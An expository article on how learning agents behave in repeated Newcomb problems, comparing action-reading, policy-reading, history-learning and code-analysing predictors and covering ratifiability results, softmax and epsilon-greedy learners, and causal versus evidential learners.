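# Learning in repeated Newcomb problems: when agents find the best policy, and when distrust of the predictor stops them

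## Newcomb's problem played many times

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome depends on things it does not know. The agent faces a transparent box that holds a small sum and an opaque box that holds either a large sum or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, sometimes called Omega, has already forecast the choice and put the large sum in the opaque box if and only if it expected one-boxing. The philosopher Robert Nozick presented the problem in 1969 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had formulated it first.

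In the repeated version, an agent plays many rounds with the same predictor and sees the outcome of each. It can then try to learn a good policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history of observations. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent will end up with the best policy, and much of the disagreement concerns what information the predictor uses to make its forecast.

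Nozick put $1,000 in the transparent box and $1,000,000 (or nothing) in the opaque one. Smaller numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow, and Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use 1 and 10:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
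| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

Two-boxing yields exactly 1 more than one-boxing in either column, which is the dominance argument for taking both boxes. But if the predictor is accurate, agents who take both boxes nearly always end up in the right-hand column and those who take one box in the left.

Decision theorists have drawn different conclusions from this. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) sum up each main theory by the question its followers ask. A follower of causal decision theory asks which physical act would cause the best outcome. The contents of the opaque box are already settled, so she takes both boxes. A follower of evidential decision theory asks which act she would be most glad to learn she had performed. One-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so she one-boxes. A follower of functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares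 propose, asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure, so she treats the forecast as varying with the output and also one-boxes.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *a*, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing then pays 10 with probability *a* and 0 otherwise, which is 10*a* on average. Two-boxing always pays the 1 in the transparent box, and the predictor's mistakes add 10 with probability 1 − *a*, so its average is 10(1 − *a*) + 1. One-boxing is better when

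10*a* > 10(1 − *a*) + 1, that is, when *a* > 0.55.

At 99% accuracy, one-boxing averages 9.9 and two-boxing 1.1. With Nozick's original sums, the threshold falls to 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough for one-boxing to earn more on average.

A causal decision theorist will reject the first step of the calculation, because she thinks the opaque box is full with some probability *r* that does not depend on what she does. One-boxing is then worth 10*r* and two-boxing is worth 10*r* + 1, whatever the value of *r*. Both sides accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether an agent comparing two choices should let the probability of a full box change with the choice.

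The agent might also randomize, one-boxing with probability *p*. Aryal and colleagues give the predictor access to *p* and have it forecast one-boxing with probability *p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*). This equals *p* when *a* is 1, and 0.5 regardless of *p* when *a* is 0.5. With the payoff table, it gives an average reward of 11 − 10*a* + *p*(20*a* − 11). The coefficient of *p* changes sign at the threshold of 0.55, so the best *p* is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. At exactly 0.55, every *p* earns 5.5. Their simulated agent chose correctly at each accuracy they tried, but they point out that it had nothing to learn, since they had given it the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

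### What repetition changes

The agent in Nozick's story knows that the predictor is reliable because the story stipulates it. In the discussion beneath Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), the learning theorist Vanessa Kosoy asked where an actual agent would get such an assumption. She argued that decision theorists usually separate the question of how an agent gets a model of the world from the question of how it should choose once it has one, and then set the first aside. Kosoy thinks the two questions can't be treated separately, because a type of model only means something together with an algorithm for learning models of that type. Learning normally takes a sequence of rounds, so she turns to the repeated problem. Abram Demski, who disagreed with her about much else in that exchange, said he very much agreed that learning and decision theory belong together.

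In the easiest case, the predictor is right 90% of the time about each act, and the agent takes each option a hundred times. Its one-boxing rounds will average about 9 and its two-boxing rounds about 2. The agent can find the better choice by comparing these averages. It does not need a view on causation, evidence or decision procedures, and nobody has to tell it how accurate the predictor is.

In a single round, the forecast is already fixed when the agent chooses. Apart from any information it provides, repetition may also let a choice in one round influence later forecasts. Depending on the predictor, this can give even a strict causal decision theorist a reason to one-box.

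### Four kinds of predictor

The predictors are easier to tell apart when an agent tosses a fair coin every round, one-boxing on heads and two-boxing on tails.

An *action-reading* predictor's forecast tracks the action the agent actually takes, including how the coin lands. If the predictor never errs, the agent receives 10 on every heads and 1 on every tails. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), note that most versions of Newcomb's problem have a predictor like this, with fixed accuracy and an agent that cannot randomize unpredictably. They add that such a problem can be represented by an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in which outcomes depend only on the current state and action. Perfect prediction is still a strong assumption because, as Kosoy observed, it requires either an agent that behaves deterministically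 or access to the agent's random bits.

A *policy-reading* predictor knows that the agent one-boxes with probability one half but cannot foresee the toss. Bell and colleagues model it by filling the box with the same probability with which the agent one-boxes. For the coin-tosser, the box is then full half the time, however the coin falls. One-boxing (heads) brings 5 on average and two-boxing (tails) brings 6. The agent averages 5.5 over all rounds, the same as with the action-reading predictor. But if it compares its rounds, two-boxing now looks better by 1, whereas with the action-reading predictor one-boxing looked better by 9. The best policy is still to one-box always, which earns 10 with either predictor. Bell and colleagues think the policy-reading version is more realistic for software, since a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code may be able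 to work out the probabilities.

They also give an example from traffic. Suppose an automated car is tested by having it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers cannot tell which day it is. The trial may well favour careful driving. But once a whole fleet drives carefully and people know it, drivers start cutting in front of these cars, and careful driving becomes slower and loses some of its safety benefit. A trial that varies only the daily action will not measure this effect, because the other drivers are responding to the policy.

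A *history-learning* predictor forecasts from past choices. The simplest one expects the agent to repeat its previous choice. Within a round, the coin-tosser again averages 5 on heads and 6 on tails, because each toss is independent of the last. But it averages 10.5 in the round after heads and 0.5 in the round after tails. An agent that tracks delayed effects can therefore discover that one-boxing fills the next box, and Kosoy expects a learning agent facing this kind of predictor to converge to one-boxing.

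The last kind of predictor *analyses source code and ignores the choices*. Suppose it inspects the agent's program once, before the first round, and then treats the box the same way in every round. The coin-tosser gets 10 or 11 each time if the box is full, and 0 or 1 if it is empty. Two-boxing always earns 1 more and never reduces later earnings, so Kosoy expects convergence to two-boxing here. If the predictor foresaw this, it left the box empty in every round, and the agent earns 1 a round where a program that could only one-box would have earned 10. A predictor that reread the code before each round to work out the agent's current probabilities would be policy-reading, since its forecasts would change with the agent's behaviour.

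In the exchange under Finnveden's post, Kosoy first made the broader claim that any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards by trial and error) converges to one-boxing in the repeated problem because one-boxing gets the money. This cannot be true for every predictor, and she narrowed the claim in later comments. Besides the code-analysing case, she mentioned a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities, and said an agent would find this behaviour hard to discover empirically.

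### One round, many rounds and a known last round

In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2005) argues that repetition reverses the right answer. The paper starts from David Lewis's argument that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one-boxing corresponds to cooperating, then results from game theory imply that a player should two-box in a single game and one-box in a game repeated an indefinite number of times. Schmidt-Petri adds that Nozick's description could fit either game, which would explain why both answers appeal to people.

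This explains the intuitions well, but it rests on treating the predictor as a player with its own payoffs and a reason to reward cooperation. Lewis's identification is also debated. Badici, who calls it the one-problem thesis, maintains that Newcomb's problem has enough game-theoretic content for two of them side by side to count as a strategic game. That claim does not extend to a single Newcomb problem with a mechanical predictor. Bell and colleagues deliberately do not assume that whatever responds to the agent's policy responds rationally, and they say that some of their problems therefore do not fit comfortably into game theory.

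Calculating the incentive doesn't require treating the predictor as a player. Suppose an agent has a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies the value of a reward for each round it has to wait. If the agent has been one-boxing and the history-learning predictor expects it to repeat its last choice, switching to two-boxing for one round gains it 1 now (11 instead of 10) but loses it 10 in the next round, when the box will be empty. One-boxing is therefore better if 10γ > 1, which means γ must be above 0.1. Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* describes another way to read a discount factor, as the player's probability that there will be a next round. On that reading, one-boxing is worthwhile if the agent sees a better than one-in-ten chance of meeting this predictor again.

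Demski was troubled by agents on the wrong side of such a threshold. An agent that discounts steeply may two-box at every meeting and still wish it were the kind of agent that predictably one-boxes. Kosoy replied that this agent prefers short-term gain, so two-boxing is correct for it. She added that the agents that interest her start out ignorant and need shallow discounting, "otherwise there is no time to learn". She uses "convergence" to mean what happens as the discount factor approaches 1, not what a steep discounter does in a future it hardly values.

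A known last round raises a different difficulty. Spohn, a causal decision theorist who accepts two-boxing in the single game, sets out the standard backward-induction argument for the prisoner's dilemma and treats the repeated Newcomb problem as its counterpart. In the final round, cooperating cannot influence later play, so both players defect. Both know this in the round before, so cooperating there cannot influence later play either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Spohn finds this conclusion intolerable and calls players who meet many times and never manage to cooperate "terribly silly". The usual escape of assuming endless repetition does not satisfy him, because people can be sure they will play at most, say, a million times. He proposes instead that a rational agent that recognises the trap should change what it values until cooperation becomes the better choice.

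How much of this applies to Newcomb's problem again depends on the predictor. The argument requires a predictor that works out what the agent will do at the end, and one that merely copies the agent's previous choice doesn't do this. Against the copying predictor, the agent gains 1 by two-boxing in the final round, but two-boxing one round earlier would gain 1 and then lose 10 in the next. The agent should therefore one-box until the final round, so the unravelling never starts.

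### The vocabulary of learning

A *hypothesis* is a description of how the environment might behave, such as "the predictor is right 90% of the time" or "the predictor guesses at random". A *prior* assigns each hypothesis a probability before any evidence. If an agent starts with probability one half on each of these two hypotheses, one-boxes three times and finds the box full each time, it should raise the probability of the 90% hypothesis to about 85%, because three full boxes have probability 0.729 under that hypothesis and 0.125 under guessing. In games with several learners, a hypothesis may also concern another player's policy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) builds a class of policies that includes every computable one.

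*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. With only the two hypotheses above, this assumption fails for a predictor that copies the agent's last choice, because that predictor's accuracy is not fixed. The agent keeps updating anyway, and Aryal and colleagues warn that it can then become confidently wrong. They also doubt that any tractable set of hypotheses could contain a complete description of a world that includes the agent itself.

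*Exploration* means taking an action that currently looks worse in order to learn its consequences. An agent that has always two-boxed has only seen what two-boxing pays, and it must give up a sure 1 to find out what happens when it leaves the transparent box. A common way to explore is to take the action that looks best most of the time and another action with some small probability.

Exploring is dangerous where there are *traps*, actions whose harm no later choices can undo. For example, a predictor might leave the opaque box empty forever after the first time the agent two-boxes. After a single experiment, the agent then loses 9 in every later round, because it can get at most the 1 in the transparent box instead of 10. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, even under realizability, when the truth is among a Bayesian agent's hypotheses, the agent may fail to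 learn to act optimally if one wrong action can mean a permanent loss. An agent that gives a lot of weight to the possibility of traps may not explore at all, so suspicion of the predictor can keep it from learning.

*Regret* is the difference between what some standard of comparison would have earned and what the agent earned. Against an action-reading predictor with 90% accuracy, an agent that two-boxes for 20 rounds and one-boxes for the next 80 expects to earn 760 in total. One-boxing in every round would have earned an expected 900, so the regret is 140. Regret is harder to calculate with other predictors, because a different policy might also have changed the forecasts. External regret keeps the forecasts fixed, while policy regret lets them change with the policy.

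## First view: learn what each action pays

In the repeated problem, a very simple agent keeps a running average of what each action has paid and usually takes the action with the higher average. In the comments under Finnveden's post, Kosoy claimed that any reinforcement learner will come to one-box, which covers this agent and many more elaborate ones. She found this notable because a reinforcement learner looks, at first sight, like a causal decision theorist. When Finnveden questioned the comparison, she explained that in the learner's model, past actions and observations cause the next observation, but nothing causes the actions, which the agent sets freely. A philosopher's causal model of Newcomb's problem would have no arrow from the choice to the box, because the predictor filled the box beforehand. The learner doesn't know this, and because it finds the box full when it takes one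 box, it comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear.

She holds that a type of model means something only together with a way of learning it. This matters for causal decision theory, which starts from a network whose arrows stand for physical influence. A predictor that always guesses right would leave the same record of choices and payoffs as a mechanism that fills the box in response to the choice. An agent that has only this record cannot tell the two apart, so the arrows it learns do not specifically stand for physical influence.

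Finnveden agreed about the outcome but described it differently. He thinks model-free reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of actions without building a model of the world, learns the policy of evidential decision theory in most or all situations. Oesterheld (2018) had reached a similar conclusion in *Doing what has worked well in the past*. He notes that nobody can test a counterfactual, but an agent can follow the "law of effect" and repeat the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. He shows that this procedure results in evidential decision theory and calls the proof trivial. The average payoff in past one-boxing rounds is an estimate of the expected payoff given that the agent one-boxes, and evidential decision theory compares actions by the expected payoff given each action.

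### An early experiment

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, had already tried simple learners on a Newcomb problem. In their story, two oil wells are leaking on the seabed. A robot and a human in a small submarine each decide whether to repair a leak, and they cannot communicate. The robot's payoffs depend on its choice and on a prediction about the human:

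| | Human predicted to repair | Human predicted not to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robot repairs | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Robot does not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

Not repairing is better by 1,000 in either column, so it corresponds to two-boxing, and repairing corresponds to one-boxing. Meyer and colleagues calculate the expected payoffs from a probability *p*:

repair: −2,000*p* − 4,000(1 − *p*)

no repair: −3,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)

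Repairing is better when *p* is above 0.75. This threshold is higher than the box problem's 0.55 because the sure gain is larger relative to the amount that depends on the forecast. Here it is half that amount (1,000 against 2,000), while in the box problem it is a tenth.

Meyer and colleagues describe *p* as the likelihood that the other party cooperates, but in these formulas it is the accuracy of an action-reading predictor. The favourable column has probability *p* if the robot repairs, and the unfavourable column has probability *p* if it doesn't. If the human had repaired with probability *p* whatever the robot did, not repairing would have been better for the robot by 1,000 at every *p*, so there would have been no threshold.

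The main learner used SARSA, a standard algorithm that moves its estimate for an action part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next action. The learning rate was 0.1, so the estimate moved a tenth of the way each time. The discount factor was 0.9 and the exploration probability was 0.1. A second learner averaged the payoffs of each action, and a third agent, included for comparison, calculated expected utility directly. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

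SARSA learned not to repair when *p* was near 0 and to repair when it was near 1. When *p* was around 0.75, it chose at random. This reduced its average payoff only slightly, since both actions have an average payoff of −2,500 at the threshold. The averaging learner behaved similarly and came even closer to the expected-utility solution.

They also let two learners play a prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned not to repair when each received only its own payoff, and to repair when both received the sum of the two payoffs. This game had no predictor tying one agent's choice to the other's, so an agent's choice to repair did not mean that its partner would repair too. The experiments support Kosoy's claim for predictors that track the action with fixed accuracy, but they did not test a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities.

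### Environments that respond to the policy

Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process* to cover such predictors. Like a Markov decision process, it has states, actions, a rule for moving between states, a rule for rewards and a discount factor. But the next state and the reward may depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and the action. The rules must also give an outcome for actions that the policy never takes, so they determine what would happen if an agent that one-boxes with certainty took both boxes just once.

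Newcomb's problem with a policy-reading predictor needs only one state. Bell and colleagues put 5 in the transparent box instead of 1, which does not affect the argument.

They study *value-based* learners, which estimate the value of each action in each state and use these estimates to choose. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries something else. A *softmax* agent chooses each action with probability proportional to *e*^(*Q*/β), where *Q* is its estimate for the action and β is called the temperature. At a high temperature, the agent chooses almost at random. As the temperature falls towards zero, it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate.

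### Where a learner can settle

A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes is a best action, given that the agent follows that policy. The term comes from ratificationism, a doctrine in philosophical decision theory. Roughly, its supporters call a decision rational only if no other act would have a higher expected utility than the one it picks, supposing the agent has made that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act.

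Their central theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, its limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions. First, the agent must become greedy in the limit, so that it almost always takes an action whose estimated value is the highest or extremely close to it. Second, if the policy converges, the agent's estimates must converge to the true values under the limiting policy.

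The theorem holds because the agent cannot settle on a policy under which some other action would pay more. It keeps trying that action occasionally, so its estimates eventually reflect the difference. Because the agent is greedy, it then switches to the better action.

The widely used algorithms SARSA, Expected SARSA and Q-learning meet the accuracy condition when they store their estimates in a table, explore every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates. The proof also requires the environment to be *continuous*, meaning that a small change in the agent's probabilities changes the environment's response only slightly. Bell and colleagues think this is realistic in many cases. A predictor with the agent's source code may still be unable to extract the exact probabilities, but it can estimate them by running the program many times. A predictor that uses such samples responds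 continuously.

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem with a policy-reading predictor, the only one is to two-box every time. Always one-boxing is not strongly ratifiable, because the box would be full and two-boxing once would bring 11 instead of 10. These learners therefore cannot converge to always one-boxing, even though it is the best policy.

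An agent that stops exploring has to meet a weaker condition. Its estimates need to be right only for the actions it keeps taking, so only those actions must have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always one-boxing. An agent that stops exploring early enough can keep one-boxing because it never learns what two-boxing would pay.

Some optimal policies still can't be learned this way. Bell and colleagues describe a problem in which the first of two actions always pays exactly 1 more than the second, but both payoffs fall steeply as the agent's probabilities move away from an even split. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505. To follow it, the agent would have to keep using both actions even though it has learned that the first pays more, and a greedy learner won't do this, with or without exploration.

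### Why Kosoy's claim and the theorem are compatible

One-boxing earns 10 on average against an accurate action-reading predictor, and two-boxing earns 1. These averages stay the same however often the agent chooses each action, so a learner that compares them finds the best policy. The theorem implies the same result, because one-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here.

Against a perfect policy-reading predictor, both averages depend on the probability *p* of one-boxing. One-boxing pays 10*p* and two-boxing pays 10*p* + 1, which gives an income of 9*p* + 1 over all rounds:

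| *p* | One-boxing rounds | Two-boxing rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 (if tried) | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0 (if tried) | 1 | 1 |

Two-boxing looks better by 1 in every row. A learner that gradually shifts towards the better-looking action moves down the table, and its income falls towards 1.

Suppose the agent raises *p* by 0.1. It gives up the extra 1 from the transparent box in another tenth of its rounds, which lowers its average payoff by 0.1 a round. But the opaque box is also full in another tenth of rounds, which raises the average by 1.0, for a net gain of 0.9. The agent's estimates reflect only the loss, because they compare actions taken under the same policy, and filling the opaque box more often raises the average payoff of both actions equally.

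Once a softmax agent's estimates reflect the true difference of 1, it one-boxes with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(1/β)), where β is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, this probability is about 27%, and the agent earns 3.4 a round. At 0.5, it is 12% and the agent earns 2.1, and at 0.2, it is below 1% and the agent earns about 1.06. The more closely the agent follows its estimates, the less it earns. It would earn 5.5 a round if it ignored them and tossed a coin.

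An ε-greedy agent may avoid this slide because it switches abruptly. Suppose it takes the better-looking action 90% of the time, and one-boxing currently looks better. Its one-boxing rounds average 9 and its occasional two-boxing rounds average 10. When its estimate for two-boxing rises above 9, it switches. But then the box is full only 10% of the time, so two-boxing averages 2 and the estimate soon drops below 9. The agent goes back to one-boxing and earns about 9 a round overall, though it keeps switching briefly to two-boxing. If two-boxing had looked better at the start, the agent would probably have stayed with it and earned about 2.

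This is consistent with the theorem, which limits where a policy can converge but does not guarantee that it converges. Bell and colleagues also prove results about how often an agent takes each action in the long run, for one-state problems and agents whose exploration fades to zero. If these frequencies converge, all actions with a positive frequency must pay equally well when the agent always plays them. In Newcomb's problem, constant one-boxing pays 10 and constant two-boxing pays 1, so the agent cannot settle into a 70/30 split. It can still end up one-boxing in nearly every round without its policy converging.

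The table suggests why Kosoy expected an agent to have trouble learning such a predictor's behaviour from experience. A single round shows what one action paid under the current policy, but not what either action would have paid under another policy. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy suggested that an incomplete hypothesis, which describes only some features of the environment, could capture this behaviour but would be relatively complex and difficult to learn.

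The word "any" in her claim is also too strong for a history-learning predictor that copies the agent's last choice. If an agent one-boxes with a roughly constant probability *p* and keeps one average per action, it finds the box full with probability *p* whatever it does this round. Its averages are the same as in the table, so it too learns to two-box. If the agent instead treats its last choice as part of the current state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Q-learning can then credit one-boxing with the full box in the next round, and it will learn to one-box if its discount factor is above 0.1. Kosoy argued that this kind of predictor is simple enough to be among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent will know that one-boxing for long enough fills the box. Her argument holds for an agent that has hypotheses about delayed effects, but not for one that only averages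 immediate payoffs.

### Rock-paper-scissors and other favourable cases

A value-based learner can sometimes find the best policy even against an opponent that can read its policy. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against someone who knows its probabilities and plays a best response. If the agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent plays paper. Scissors then gets the highest reward, so the agent learns to play less rock, which also makes it less exploitable. When it plays each action a third of the time, the opponent has nothing to exploit, and all three actions get the same average reward. This policy is both the best and the only ratifiable one. Bell and colleagues report that some value-based learners find it.

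Their general reason concerns zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the opponent sees the agent's policy and responds as well as possible, that policy can be ratifiable only if it is a *maximin* strategy, one that secures the highest payoff the agent can guarantee. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor instead rewards the agent for predictably one-boxing, but comparing the two actions doesn't reveal that reward.

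Another favourable case is *Death in Damascus*, a problem from Gibbard and Harper. The agent is in Damascus and can stay there or go to Aleppo. Death will come for it tomorrow, and he has already gone to the city where he expects to find it. The agent gets 10 if it avoids him and 0 if it doesn't. When Death knows how likely the agent is to choose each city but not its final choice, the best policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that favours Damascus learns that it gets more on average by choosing Aleppo, and choosing Aleppo more often also makes it less predictable.

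Bell and colleagues ran their main convergence experiment on an asymmetric version, in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. The only ratifiable policy, going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, is also the best policy and earns about 6.7. They used a softmax agent whose temperature in round *n* was *n*^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. They counted a run as successful if the agent valued going to Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds (an agent that always went there would get 5). They did 20,000 runs for each value of α, in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 runs for each of the more closely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success curve has a kink. The agent converged reliably if it cooled slowly enough.

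Even when the best policy is ratifiable, a learner may settle on a worse one. In a coordination game that Bell and colleagues describe, the agent and its opponent get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. The opponent draws its action from the agent's policy. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable, and so is choosing *a* with probability 1/3. If the agent starts out choosing *a* with probability below 1/3, *b* gives it a higher average reward, so it will tend to move towards *b* and get 1 a round instead of a possible 2.

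### When learning never settles

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An ε-greedy agent cannot converge there because it always favours one city. A ratifiable policy may also not exist if Death's behaviour does not vary continuously with the agent's policy. For example, if Death went to the city the agent was more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie, the other city would always be better, so no policy would be ratifiable.

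Softmax agents can mix evenly, but this does not help them in the *Repellor Problem*, which Bell and colleagues constructed. The problem has three actions, and its only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. Its rewards make an agent close to this policy learn, on average, to move away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that the agent's policy almost surely never converges if the agent explores forever, uses the same learning rate for every action and becomes ever more sensitive to small differences between its estimates. A softmax agent meets the last condition when its temperature falls to zero.

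A less artificial example is rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. When the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper looks best. After the agent switches to paper, scissors starts to look better, and then rock again. Bell and colleagues ran an ε-greedy agent five times with ε at 0.01, and it oscillated between actions. Each cycle was longer than the last because the agent's estimates were averages over its whole history, which took more and more rounds to change. Five runs of a softmax agent with a slowly falling temperature did not appear to converge either. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither type of agent can settle in this game.

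Settling on a policy would not help the agent here anyway. The only ratifiable policy is again an even mix, which wins, draws and loses equally often and so averages −3. Always playing rock would average 0, because the opponent would also play rock and every round would be a draw.

### Learning the value of policies

The learners in these examples assign values to actions, but an agent could assign them to policies instead. It might one-box with probability 0.9 for a hundred rounds and with probability 0.1 for the next hundred. Against the policy-reading predictor, it would average about 9.1 in the first block and about 1.9 in the second, and it could then try higher probabilities of one-boxing. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work, including Oesterheld's, on learners that assign values to whatever they choose, which may be a whole policy. Such learners usually converge to the option with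 the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider.

The difficulty is the number of policies. With one state and two actions, a policy is a single probability, but with many states it is a probability for every action in every state, so the agent cannot try each combination for a hundred rounds. Bell and colleagues mention recent attempts to learn a function that predicts the payoff of any policy. They think this avoids the failures of action values in principle, but they are unsure how practical it is. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that evaluates a list of candidate policies directly, though in Newcomb's problem it calculates their values from a description of the predictor that it received in advance.

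Bell and colleagues still expect practical methods to build on action values. Algorithms for learning them are well developed, and most real environments respond mainly to what an agent does and only partly to its policy. They hope later versions can detect when the policy itself is changing the payoffs and correct for it.

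## Second view: learn a model of causes or correlations

An agent can use its experience to build a model of how choices, forecasts and payoffs depend on one another, then use the model to predict the payoff of each choice. Unlike a list of average payoffs for each action, a model can cover situations the agent has never met. But it may contain an assumption that no amount of experience will change.

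### A causal agent that never learns

The researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a guessing game. In each round, the agent says "zero", says "one" or leaves. A predictor guesses which number the agent will say, and it is practically never wrong. If the guess is right, the agent loses 1 and plays another round. If the guess is wrong, the agent gains 3 and the game ends. Leaving ends the game without gain or loss.

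Suppose the agent follows causal decision theory and thinks the predictor has guessed "zero" with probability *q*. Then the two numbers are worth:

"one": 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1

"zero": 3(1 − *q*) − *q* = 3 − 4*q*

At *q* = 0.5, both are worth 1. At any other *q*, one is worth more than 1. The agent therefore always expects to gain at least 1 by staying, but it loses 1 every time. An agent that tossed a coin it considered unpredictable would make the same mistake, expecting exactly 1. The causal agent doesn't need a coin, because it thinks the guess has nothing to do with its choice and so says the number it considers the less likely guess.

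Experience changes *q*. Suppose the agent estimates *q* from past guesses, starting as if it had seen each guess once, and says "zero" when there is a tie. After losing the first round, it raises *q* to 2/3, says "one" and expects 1.67. But the predictor has guessed "one", so *q* returns to 0.5 and the agent says "zero" again. A cleverer agent might notice that the guesses alternate and forecast the next with near certainty. It would then say the opposite and expect almost 3, but the predictor would have foreseen this too, so better forecasting would only make the agent's expectations more wrong.

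Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give a formula that shows where the problem lies. They use *s* for a hidden state, which the agent cannot observe and its action does not causally affect. Here *s* is the guess, and in Newcomb's problem it is the content of the opaque box. To find the probability of an outcome *e* after an action *a*, the two theories add up over all hidden states:

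causal: Σ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) P(*s*)

evidential: Σ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) P(*s* | *a*)

The causal agent uses the same P(*s*) for every action. The record of matches can change P(*s*), but the formula cannot represent a connection between the guess and the action. The agent may even come to believe that the predictor is perfect at guessing what other agents will say. An evidential agent would soon leave, and so would the simple averaging learners once they found that both numbers give −1.

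A causal decision theorist might object that this agent is a straw man. A sensible agent would notice its losses and suspect that the predictor was cheating, perhaps by changing the guess after hearing the answer. If so, the choice would cause the guess, and causal decision theory would recommend leaving. The objection is fair, but it requires an agent that is uncertain about what causes what and can learn it from experience.

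### Learning the causal graph

*ACDT* (2020), short for "(a)causal decision theory", describes Armstrong's version of such an agent. A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate a choice, an ordinary causal agent removes only the arrows that lead into its decision. Armstrong's agent removes them too, but then considers possible new arrows from its decision to every other part of the graph. It learns which graph predicts best and chooses the action with the best consequences in that graph.

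After the agent has tried one-boxing and two-boxing a few times in Newcomb's problem, the graph with an arrow from its decision to the forecast will predict better than the graph without one, so the agent one-boxes. It does this without deciding whether the arrow stands for a predictor, backward causation or something else.

Suppose the agent in the guessing game considers two graphs. In the first, the guess is a fair coin toss. In the second, the choice influences the guess, which matches it 99% of the time. The agent starts 99% confident in the first graph. If it judges each round by itself, staying gains 1 on average under the first graph and loses 0.96 under the second, so it should leave once the second graph's probability exceeds about 51%. Each match multiplies the odds of the second graph by 1.98 (0.99 divided by 0.5). Seven matches raise the probability above that threshold, so the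 agent leaves after losing 7.

Armstrong admits that his agent is "somewhat slow and clunky at learning". It also has to discover that what happens to similar agents is evidence about its own situation. He suggests speeding up learning by choosing a prior that gives the graph with an accurate predictor a high probability once the agent sees evidence that would convince a person such a predictor existed.

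One commenter did not see why causality should be this flexible, and suggested that the agent could instead be uncertain about its decision theory and try several until one did well. Armstrong argues that ordinary causal decision theory already alters the causal graph when it cuts the arrows into the decision. He also points out that people learned about causality from experience, and would think of it differently if accurate predictors were common.

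Armstrong worried that an agent that learned its whole model from experience might waste a long time looking for a physical link between its choice and the box. Another participant replied that anyone who met such a predictor would suspect a trick for a while. An agent that understands physics also knows that the laws of physics already "predict" everything it does, so it should not find a predictor especially hard to accept.

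The new arrows can also be wrong, and the agent uses its data to reject those that do not improve its predictions. This test can mislead the agent when the predictor reads its policy. If the agent collects its data by choosing actions with a coin toss, an arrow from the action to the box does not improve its predictions, so the agent drops the arrow and two-boxes. For a different problem, Armstrong suggests drawing the arrows from the agent's policy or code instead of from its decision. This could help here too, but only if the agent's data came from more than one policy.

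### The evidential learner

An evidential learner only estimates how likely a full box is given each action, and does not need to know what causes what. Those estimates are enough to make it one-box against an accurate action-reading predictor.

This approach can also go wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. The evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten because petting would be evidence that it has the parasite. If the agent could observe its infection and met many kittens, it would see that petting them left its condition unchanged. The agent mistakenly applies a correlation across people to the choices of a single agent.

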